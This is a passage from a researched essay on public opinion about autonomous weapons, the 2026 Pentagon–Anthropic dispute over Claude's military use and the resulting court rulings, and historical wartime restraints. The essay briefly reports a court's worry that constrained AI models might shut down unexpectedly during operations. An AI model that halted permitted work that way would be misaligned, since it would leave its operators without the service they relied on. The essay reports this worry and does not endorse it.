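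The same surveys covered five proposals for regulating AI at home, such as government tests for programs that make important decisions about people. Support for these proposals changed by four points or less between the two years, so the seven-point drop was specific to weapons. The surveys do not show what caused the drop. Even if the cause was a worsening international climate, three quarters of the public still wanted a ban afterward.

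Republicans and Democrats supported the treaty almost equally, at 75% and 77%. In Gallup's survey, by contrast, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to support AI-enabled weapons. A treaty would also bind America's rivals, which may be why it appeals to people who would otherwise want America to keep up with them.

### Wanting the weapon and the treaty

Gallup's hypothetical question cannot show whether people would react the same way to real news. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) came closer to testing this. They surveyed 2,500 Americans and told some of them that other countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This raised support for the weapons, whether the other countries were rivals or allies.

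They conclude that concern for security can override people's opposition to weapons that many regard as taboo. Consistent with this, respondents who saw other countries as competitors, favoured a strong military or wanted the United States to dominate were more supportive. But support also rose when an ally was developing the weapons, which suggests that fear was not the only reason, since an ally's weapons are not much of a threat. People may take development by a friendly country as a sign that the weapons are acceptable, or they may not want their own country to be left behind. Comparable countries' decisions about landmines seem to have influenced Finland's right-wing parties in a similar way.

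The news about other countries raised support for building the weapons but did not visibly change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A sample of this size can miss small effects. If three equal groups read different versions, a difference of less than about five points would be hard to tell from chance.

A person can want the country to have autonomous weapons in case the talks fail and still want the talks to succeed. Governments took the same position on gas in the 1920s, when they promised not to use it first but remained free to prepare for gas warfare. This is bad news for campaigners, because such a person will not object much to an arms race while it is happening. The public may keep supporting the treaty even as the weapons it is supposed to prevent become ordinary equipment.

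### Mistakes, blame and the enemy

Opposition to autonomous weapons can also weaken even when no rival is building them. To study this, Ondřej Rosendorf and his co-authors tested three common worries in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023): that the weapons will make mistakes, that nobody will be held responsible, and that killing by machine violates human dignity.

In a survey experiment, 999 Americans imagined a UN-mandated military operation against insurgents in which the commander could send either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Each person was randomly assigned one of five versions, which differed in the risk of hitting the wrong target and in what they said about who would answer for civilian deaths. Most people were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but preferences shifted quickly towards it when its risk of error was even slightly lower than the remote-controlled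 drone's. Saying explicitly that military leaders would take responsibility made no clear difference. A follow-up survey found only limited evidence that people who worried about human dignity were more opposed.

The shift is troubling for a ban that rests on public opinion, since the software will probably improve. The study warns that the public could start to demand these weapons if they prove more reliable than human operators. But respondents had no reason to doubt the error rates in the story. During a war, the army and human rights groups would publish different figures. Kreps's experiment on drone strikes showed how much such doubts can lower support.

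Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three experiments on a representative sample of Americans, and their results seem to conflict with this. They varied how much a system decided for itself, from full human control to full machine control, and people's trust in its reliability barely changed. If people think an autonomous system is about as reliable as a human-controlled one, fear of malfunctions cannot explain much of their dislike of it. Perhaps they dislike it for other reasons but are willing to set these aside when someone promises fewer civilian deaths. The two studies also used different scenarios, so the conflict may be smaller than it looks.

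The same experiments measured whom people blamed when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the drone operator less when the machine made more of the decisions. Lawyers who oppose autonomous weapons have long warned of a "responsibility gap" in which nobody answers for a wrongful death, and the results suggest that the public would help create one. A government might benefit from this, since outrage over civilian deaths has been one of the few things that reliably lowers support for drone strikes. The experiments did not test whether blame would shift to the commanders and politicians who chose the weapon.

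Most early experiments used terrorists as the enemy and Americans as respondents, and both choices could have inflated support. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied the risk of striking the wrong target and made the enemy either a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that the enemy's identity had no significant effect on support. The risk of mistakes did affect support, and in much the same way in all four countries. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall.

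An aggressive state did not make people more permissive than terrorists did, even though an invasion by another state is what most people imagine as a major war. Both enemies were dangerous, so the comparison does not show whether either made people more permissive than they would be with no threat. The study also varied who the enemy was but not its weapons, whereas Gallup's and DiGiuseppe's respondents changed their answers in reaction to the enemy's weapons.

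### Nine countries

The widest recent comparison is the survey by Jungherr and colleagues. In each of nine countries, 1,000 people rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". The table gives the average ratings for this system and for AI that picks out possible targets for air strikes. The last two columns show, also on a scale from 1 to 7, how far people agreed that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, and how much benefit they expected from AI in general.

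| Country | Autonomous defence system | AI finds air strike targets | Machines should never decide alone | Expected benefits of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 4.67 | 6.13 | 4.37 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 4.92 | 6.17 | 4.25 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 4.93 | 6.12 | 4.11 |
| United States | 4.31 | 4.85 | 6.05 | 4.55 |
| France | 4.42 | 5.03 | 6.12 | 4.25 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.04 | 6.14 | 4.45 |
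| Spain | 4.87 | 5.22 | 6.09 | 4.69 |
| China | 4.98 | 5.41 | 5.49 | 5.24 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.38 | 5.71 | 5.00 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Differences of less than about 0.2 between countries may be due to chance, so Germany, Finland and the United States are hard to rank.

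The first and third columns are hard to reconcile. In every country people agreed, mostly very firmly, that a machine should never make a life-and-death decision without human control. Yet in eight of the nine, the average respondent leaned towards calling a system that does this appropriate. Americans did something similar when they called the bombing of civilians always wrong and then leaned towards bombing an Iranian city. The wording of the weapons question may also help explain the result. It described a defence system that destroys "enemy units", and some respondents may have pictured tanks or incoming drones instead of people. Respondents would probably have rated an attacking weapon that hunts individual soldiers less appropriate.

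The averages also leave out people who felt unable to judge. In France, 28.5% said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with about 7% in China and Taiwan. This group tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy in principle, so acceptance in Europe is probably somewhat lower than the table shows.

General attitudes to AI predicted the answers better than moral objections did. Respondents whose expectations of AI were one standard deviation above average rated the autonomous system 0.74 points higher, while those whose principled objection to lethal autonomy was one standard deviation stronger than average rated it only 0.17 points lower. Across all six uses, the principled objection had almost no effect. Only about 5% of the variation in overall support was between countries, and differences in attitudes such as optimism about AI accounted for nearly half of that.

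If people come to like the AI they use at home and at work, they may therefore also grow more relaxed about AI weapons, and a scandal over a civilian product could have the opposite effect. But the survey measured both attitudes only once, so it cannot show that changing one would change the other.

### Israel, Taiwan and Ukraine

Israel has fought repeated wars and builds some of these weapons. Its Harpy drone searches for enemy radar and dives into it, and its operators cannot stop it once it has found a target. In the 2018 poll, 41% of Israelis supported using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 41% opposed it, compared with 22% and 61% across all 26 countries, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries*. Only Indians were more supportive, with 50% in favor and 37% opposed.

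Hostile neighbours could explain both results, but they do not explain the rest of the list well. Brazil came third, with 36% in favour, although it has no hostile neighbour. Support in Poland, which borders Russia and Belarus, was average, at 22%. Israel's sample of 500 has a margin of error of more than four points, and the survey took place almost five years before the Gaza war.

Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, describes an experiment that tests how Americans judge drone strikes depending on whether a human operator or a machine decides, and whether words or pictures dehumanize the targets. His team is repeating it with a representative sample of Israelis to see how the war in Gaza affects the answers, but he had no results to report as of November 2025. Because no earlier Israeli survey used the same design, the team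 will be able to compare Israelis at war with Americans at peace, but not Israelis before and after the war began.

Taiwan faces the threat of a Chinese invasion, and its respondents gave the autonomous defence system the highest rating in the nine-country survey. Threat alone may not explain this, because Finland, which had just left the mine ban because of Russia, gave the third-lowest rating. Finns were also more willing than Taiwanese to accept war as a policy. Taiwanese respondents supported the system most even though they agreed more strongly than those of any other country that military force is never justified, averaging 5.48 out of 7.

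The Taiwanese and the Chinese are both optimistic about AI, though the Chinese face no comparable threat of invasion. Finns expected the least benefit from it of any public in the survey. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI, but the effect was small. A Finn who completely trusted Russia would rate military AI only about 0.3 points lower than one who completely distrusted Russia. In these data, the threat from a neighbour matters somewhat, but less than people's view of the technology.

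In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 60% of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, close to the international average, but in the two later studies Chinese respondents were among the most supportive. Opinion may have changed as AI became a source of national pride, but the questions differed too much to tell.

Neither the Ipsos poll nor the nine-country survey included Ukraine, the country with the most experience of these weapons. Autonomous drones and ground robots have become an important part of its defence. Lushenko writes that Russia uses Lancet drones to attack preselected targets without human oversight, and that Ukraine also has drones that strike autonomously. The condition in Gallup's question is no longer hypothetical for Ukrainians, and arguably not for Americans either, so some of the opposition in US polls may come from people who do not know how far the technology has spread.

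### The UN talks

At the end of 2026, no treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In 2016 they set up a group of government experts to draft recommendations. According to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, the talks had made no substantive progress by 2023 because of a growing split between states that wanted to explore what the weapons could do and states that worried about their effects on people. The convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. The experts' latest mandate was to work out the elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

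Campaigners have therefore looked for another forum, in which willing countries could agree on a ban among themselves, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 for a non-binding resolution that called for further talks in New York. Russia voted against it. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026.

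A treaty without the countries that build the weapons would have the same weakness as the mine ban, which Russia never joined. The United States opposed a ban when the Maryland researchers ran their 2025 survey, and it had been developing autonomous weapons under its Replicator programme since 2023. Three quarters of the Americans surveyed, in both parties, disagreed with their government's position once they had heard the arguments. This opposition seems to have done the government little political harm, since most people never hear those arguments, and Horowitz had noted years earlier that Americans did not feel strongly about the subject.

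## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the war with Iran

In late February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the US government use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Pollsters asked Americans about limits on military AI just before the war and again within days of its start, so these polls are the closest thing so far to a real-world test of how war affects public support for limits on AI.

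### Two conditions in a contract

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, which let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude. Neither side disputed these facts, which come from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

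In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered Pentagon officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the condition on autonomous weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them, given how grave a mistake could be. He defended the condition on surveillance by arguing that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect people much. He accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

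Pentagon officials objected to a company having a say over the two uses, but they did not defend either one. Hegseth told Amodei that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

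Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, also had practical worries. He said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had expected the military to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception. In January, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

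The two sides therefore disagreed much more about who should decide how the military uses AI than about how it should be used. Even Hegseth's supporters can tell a pollster that a human should approve every killing.

### The blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

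More than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and gave the Pentagon six months to phase out its products. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal decision, Michael wrote to Amodei about their latest draft that "we are very close here".

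OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, signed a deal with the Pentagon. On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had rushed the agreement. The revised version prohibits using its technology for domestic surveillance of US citizens and includes language on autonomous weapons, but leaves a lot of ambiguity, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk*. Some form of Anthropic's two limits therefore remained in the contract of the company that replaced it.

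Anthropic's stand was popular with consumers. Claude overtook ChatGPT in US phone downloads for the first time that weekend, according to The Washington Times (2026). A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Markey's office (2026) called the threats "a chilling abuse of government power". A bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate. So far, judges have influenced the dispute far more than legislators have.

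### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. That case concerned a 2010 law that covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a military system. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model, and it had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access a model the military was already using. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press.

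Lin called the blacklisting unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before he called the company a national security threat, and that officials were now discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but said the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

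The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted a similar argument on 25 September and upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers "any person" who might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever their motive. Anthropic has no remote off switch, but it shapes how each new version behaves, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

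Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings interpret different laws, so both can stand. They both allow the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, but differ on whether it may also put a damaging label on a company that refuses its demands.

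The war made judges more reluctant to undo the blacklisting, though it did not cause it, since the blacklisting came the day before the war began. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the blacklisting while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

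On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, and the designation remained in force.

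### A war without a rally

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, but Trump got no rally effect. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,282 adults taken during the strikes, 27% approved of them, 43% disapproved and 29% were not sure. Trump's approval rating was 39%, a point lower than the week before, according to Lange (2026), in *Just 1 in 4 Americans Supports US Strikes on Iran*.

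Later polls showed no more support for the war. The table draws on Ipsos' *More Americans disapprove than approve of U.S. strikes against Iran* (2026), the Council on Foreign Relations' *Americans Are Skeptical About Operation Epic Fury*, Loffman's *Majority of Americans oppose military action in Iran, new poll finds* (2026), and AP-NORC's *Most say the United States’ recent military actions against Iran* (2026) and *Most say the war with Iran is not worth fighting* (2026). It also includes two Quinnipiac University surveys of voters, *60% of Voters Think U.S. Military Action Against Iran Was Not Worth* (2026) and *6 in 10 Voters Oppose U.S. Military Action in Iran* (2026). The last column leaves out people without an opinion.

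| Poll | Question | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 28 February to 1 March | Approve of the strikes | 27% | 43% | 39% |
| YouGov, early March | Right or wrong decision | 31% | 45% | 41% |
| Marist, early March | Support the military action | 44% | 56% | 44% |
| AP-NORC, 19–23 March | Gone too far, or not | 39% | 60% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac, published 24 June | Worth it | 34% | 60% | 36% |
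| AP-NORC, 23–27 July | Worth fighting | 33% | 64% | 34% |
| Quinnipiac, published 29 July | Support the military action | 34% | 60% | 36% |

Most of the gap between the first three polls disappears if you leave out undecided respondents. About two in five people with an opinion backed the war at the start, and slightly more than a third did by the summer, after a ceasefire collapsed. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll at the end of July, 69% said Trump had not clearly explained the war's goals (Erickson and Lange, 2026, *Just one in three Americans back Iran war*).

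In 2001, fear and trust in the government both jumped, and together they made way for new government powers. In March 2026, 55% of Americans thought Iran was a minor threat or no threat, according to Michigan Public (2026). Only 27% trusted Trump to make the right decisions about using force abroad, about the same as in February. But Quinnipiac University's *U.S. Military Action Against Iran* (2026) found that more than three quarters of voters thought the war was likely to lead to a terrorist attack on American soil. They seem to have viewed the war more as a cause of that danger than as protection from it.

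The polls from that spring show public opinion on AI limits during a distant and disputed war. They provide little evidence of how opinion would change after an attack on the United States. The war's unpopularity may even have increased support for the limits, since people who disliked the war had another reason to distrust the technology used to fight it.

### Before and after the first strikes

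Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February, three days before the war, and 79% said that a person should always make the final decision to use lethal force. ITIF paid for the survey and published it as *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Between 6 and 8 March, in the second week of the war, Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults for ARI, and 73% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can take a life.

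The six-point fall is probably not due to chance, which would rarely produce a gap of more than about three points between samples of this size. But it may reflect the different questions rather than the war. In February people judged a general principle, and in March they judged a rule that the government would impose on AI systems. Someone can think that humans should decide and still hesitate over a legal requirement. In the March sample, 15% said they weren't sure, and 85% of those who took a position backed the rule.

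The March survey shows how much wording matters, because the same 2,200 people answered several versions of the question. Agreement was 75% for the general statement about "meaningful human judgment" and 73% for required approval. But when asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, only 57% said no and 29% said yes. The war can't explain these differences, since the answers come from a single survey. They are as large as 18 points, three times the gap between the February and March polls.

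Answers on surveillance moved the other way. In February, 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous and 30% called it necessary for safety. In March, 62% said the government should not be allowed to use AI to track Americans' communications and movements continuously, and 24% said it should. Probably neither this pair of numbers nor the pair on human control measures a change. If both did, war would have weakened support for human control while strengthening opposition to surveillance.

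A week into the war, nearly three quarters of Americans still wanted a human to approve lethal force and only 13% were opposed, so the polls rule out a collapse in public support.

### Who should set the limits

Most of the polls on the dispute had a sponsor or pollster with some interest in the subject. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that ARI's president, Brad Carson, was among the former officials who asked Congress to investigate the blacklisting. Demand Progress, which campaigns against government surveillance, paid for a Data for Progress poll of 1,251 likely voters and released it as *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026). Change Research published its own survey in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), as did Slingshot Strategies in *Americans on AI, in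 their own words* (2026) and EMI, a market research company, in a short report (2026). The university pollster Quinnipiac covered military AI in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Bloomberg's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) gives the Quinnipiac figures.

| Poll | What people judged | More cautious answer | More permissive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 25 February | Companies may restrict military uses, or must give full access | 53% | 29% |
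| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | Government power to compel access for military operations | 53% | no figure |
| Demand Progress, 6–8 March | The same, for analysing citizens' personal data | 66% | no figure |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | Siding with Anthropic or with Hegseth | 47% | 31% |
| Quinnipiac University, mid-March | AI selecting military targets | slight majority | 36% |
| Slingshot Strategies, 23 March to 3 April | AI used to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran | no figure | plurality |
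| EMI, published in May | AI firms working on national security | 32% | 31% |

ITIF and Demand Progress both found 53% against making companies give the military full access. The result does not simply reflect what advocacy groups wanted, because a poll for The Economist also found more support than opposition for limits on the military's use of AI tools, according to YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026). Change Research's description of the dispute may have helped Anthropic a little by saying that the company's rules were there "to prevent misuse".

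EMI found no majority either way, but it asked the much broader question of whether AI firms should work with the government on national security at all. The largest group, 37%, neither supported nor opposed it. EMI recruited respondents from several online panels, the pools of people who sign up to take surveys, and support ranged from 22% in one panel to 42% in another. A pollster who used a single panel could have reported either number, so small differences between online polls about this dispute mean little.

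More people supported protecting Americans' own data than supported limits on the battlefield, much as people after 9/11 had been most protective of the rights they might need themselves. In Demand Progress's poll, even among Republicans, 52% said the government should not be able to force companies to help it analyse citizens' personal data. In the ARI survey, 60% had little or no trust in the federal government not to abuse AI surveillance.

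Party loyalty affected views of the dispute far more than views of the principle. In February, 81% of both Democrats and Republicans said a human should always make the final decision on lethal force. In Change Research's March poll, 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 4% with Hegseth, while 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14% with Anthropic. Independents favoured Anthropic by 60% to 17%, and voters from military families by 44% to 35%.

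Republicans had been less united before Trump attacked the company. In the ITIF survey, taken two days earlier, 44% of Republicans who had heard of the dispute called penalising Anthropic necessary for national security and 39% called it government overreach. The later question was about taking sides and went to all registered voters, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, the change is consistent with people taking their cue from the president. At the time of the earlier poll, 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about the dispute, so they had little else to go on.

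The public showed no clear wish to punish Anthropic. ARI's pollsters asked what the government should do if a company refuses to allow its AI to be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The largest group, 41%, wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards. Another 16% would have banned the company from doing business in the country, 12% would have required it to allow those uses, and 31% weren't sure. The government blacklisted Anthropic anyway, and judges rather than voters limited the blacklisting.

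### When the question described the targets

Most of these polls asked about hypothetical uses of AI, though the Pentagon was already using it in the war. The US military confirmed it used advanced AI tools against Iran and said humans made the final decisions. Reports also revealed that Claude was among the tools used in Venezuela and Iran. Quinnipiac polled 1,397 adults by phone in mid-March, after those reports, and a slight majority opposed using AI to select military targets.

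Slingshot Strategies got a warmer response when it described what AI had done in the war. It asked 1,087 adults open questions, recorded their spoken answers and sorted them into categories. It first described Anthropic's refusal and the blacklisting and asked how people felt about AI in war. Most of the answers were negative. For the next question, it told people that, according to the military, AI had helped to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, half of them in the first 24 hours, at a pace impossible without it. More people then expressed support than any other view.

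The same people answered both questions, so the difference can't come from the sample. But the wording of the questions favored opposite answers. One introduced AI through a company's ethical objection to it, and the other described a military success in the Pentagon's own words, without mentioning mistakes or civilian deaths. Gallup's respondents had shifted similarly the year before when asked to imagine rivals building AI weapons first. Identifying targets for a person to approve also differs from letting a machine fire, so someone could support the first and still want everything Anthropic had asked for.

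Some respondents raised civilian deaths unprompted. Those who objected most strongly cited the bombing of a girls' school, which the question did not mention, as proof that AI targeting was already failing. They assumed that AI had helped choose the target. Kreps's experiment on drone strikes suggests that support would have been much lower if Slingshot had told everyone about the school.

Nobody seems to have run that test. Pollsters kept asking about the war through the summer, but later polls on AI targeting are hard to find. Pollsters have not established whether support for human control changed as the war dragged on, or whether the school bombing changed many minds. Concern about AI targeting continued. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics told a September hearing in Washington that the military may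 be finding targets faster than people can check them.

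## Why some restraints held and others fell

Most Americans agreed with Anthropic that a human should approve lethal force, but the government still blacklisted the company. Public opinion and government policy diverged in most of the seven cases, so the table lists them separately.

| Restraint | Wartime shock | Measured change in opinion | Recovery | Practice and law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using gas first | American losses in the Pacific, 1943–45 | Opposition fell from 71% to 49% in nine months, but the question also changed | No repeated polls; outrage over tear gas by 1965 | Armies broke the 1899 ban in 1915. The United States kept Roosevelt's promise in 1945 and ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1975 |
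| Sparing civilians from bombing | The Blitz; the war with Japan | British approval of bombing German civilians rose from 46% to 54%; 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings | Approval of the atomic bombings fell to 53% by 1990 | Both sides bombed cities. A treaty forbade attacks on civilians in 1977. Nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945 |
| Limits on surveillance and detention | 9/11 | The share expecting to give up liberties rose from 32% to 61% | Half the rise faded in about four and a half years | Congress loosened the limits within weeks and restored a few in 2015 |
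| Ban on assassination | 9/11 | Support for trying to kill Saddam Hussein rose from 34% to 50% | Support for killing known terrorists fell from 77% to 65% by 2005 | The ban stayed in force, but presidents ordered killings under wartime powers |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | No polls of the public; Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave | Too soon to tell | Five countries left and 162 remain. Ukraine, a member, uses mines |
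| Opposition to autonomous weapons | Imagined: rivals build them first | American support was 39%, or 53% when the question mentioned rivals | Does not apply | No treaty; several countries build them |
| Anthropic's two conditions on military AI | War with Iran | Support for human control was 79% before the war and 73% just after it began, on different questions | No later polls | The government blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI's contract kept some form of both limits |

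The size of a change in public opinion was a poor predictor of whether a restraint held. In June 1945 two in five Americans accepted the use of gas, but the United States did not use it. In 2001 most Americans opposed easier wiretapping, but the president secretly expanded wiretapping. Finland left the mine ban without any clear sign of what most voters wanted. Scholars have therefore looked for other explanations, such as the habits of armies and the behaviour of the enemy.

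### What armed forces had prepared for

Jeffrey Legro's book *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares restraints on gas, on bombing civilians, and on submarine attacks against merchant ships, all of which the main European powers had accepted before the Second World War. A protocol agreed in London in 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until the people on board were safe. Obeying it meant surfacing, which gave up surprise and left the submarine vulnerable. Germany accepted the protocol, but on the day Britain entered the war a German submarine, against orders, torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning. By August 1940 Germany was sinking ships around Britain on sight. Within hours of Pearl Harbor, the United States ordered its submarines to do the same to Japanese ships.

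The submarine rule was the most precise of the three, and it fell first. No treaty backed the promise not to bomb civilians, which lasted until 1940, while the gas ban held throughout the war in Europe. Legro explains this order by each service's culture, its shared beliefs about how to win wars, which shape what it buys and trains for. The German navy had come close to starving Britain with submarines in 1917 and prepared to try again. The Royal Navy relied on battleships, saw little use for submarines and followed the rule for longer. Britain's air force had justified its independence from the army by its ability to bomb an enemy's homeland. No major army was keen on gas.

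British bombing is Legro's best case, because the public played so little part in it. Wrage's *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* cites the philosopher Michael Walzer's report that as late as 1944 most Britons believed the raids were aimed only at military targets. In 1942 the Air Ministry had told its crews to aim at civilian morale. Finland's army, which had planned around mines for decades, also fits Legro's theory well.

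Public opinion, much of it foreign, mattered at the start of the war. According to Wrage, Britain at first refused to bomb even German warships in dry dock for fear of hitting civilians, and its leaders worried that killing innocent people would lose them American sympathy.

Other decisions went against what the armed forces had prepared for. American submarine crews had trained mainly to attack warships, but they were sent to sink merchant ships because Japan depended on imported oil and food. In 1945 the US Army's chief of staff wanted to use gas, but Roosevelt's promise not to use it first was an obstacle. By 1950 the US Air Force had built its war plans around the atomic bomb, but Truman did not use it in Korea. Legro's explanation works best for choices that political leaders left to the armed forces.

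### Breaches that the enemy can see and answer

James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, puts more weight on what each side expects of the other. In *Order within Anarchy*, he explains that restraint requires both sides to know the rule, expect the other to follow it, and be able to tell a deliberate breach from one caused by poor discipline. Ratifying a treaty creates these expectations publicly. If one side then breaks the rule, the other can retaliate in kind, and fear of retaliation restrains both.

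Morrow tested the idea on every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991. IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), which includes draft chapters of the book, describes how his team graded each country's conduct towards each of its enemies on nine subjects, such as gas, prisoners and aerial bombing. In the 947 cases with direct evidence, countries fully complied in 41%, committed only minor or occasional major violations in 32%, committed major violations often in 21%, and ignored the rule in 6%.

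Enemies tended to behave alike, scoring within one grade of each other in more than 90% of cases. When both had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's conduct tracked the other's between 28% and 162% more closely than otherwise. The subject of the rule mattered even more, with countries complying best with rules on gas and worst with rules on civilians. Soldiers can use gas only if commanders issue it, so a gas attack is almost certainly policy. But any armed soldier can shoot a civilian or a prisoner, and an enemy who mistakes such a crime for policy may retaliate and start a cycle of reprisals that neither government wanted.

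In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, Chilton reports that about 4% of Western prisoners died in German camps during the Second World War, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had all ratified the treaties on prisoners, and the Soviet Union had not. But Nazi leaders also regarded Slavs as inferior and planned the war in the east as one of extermination, so they might have starved Soviet prisoners even if the Soviet Union had ratified the treaties.

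American restraint over gas in 1945 is the hardest case for Morrow to explain. Neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Geneva Protocol, and Japan could barely retaliate. In Morrow's data, democracies that have not ratified a treaty have the worst record of following its rules. Morrow also argues that if a rule survives until late in a war, the side close to winning is more likely to break it, because it no longer fears retaliation and one more victory may end the fighting. Marshall's proposal to use gas and the atomic bombings ten weeks later both followed this logic, but the gas proposal failed.

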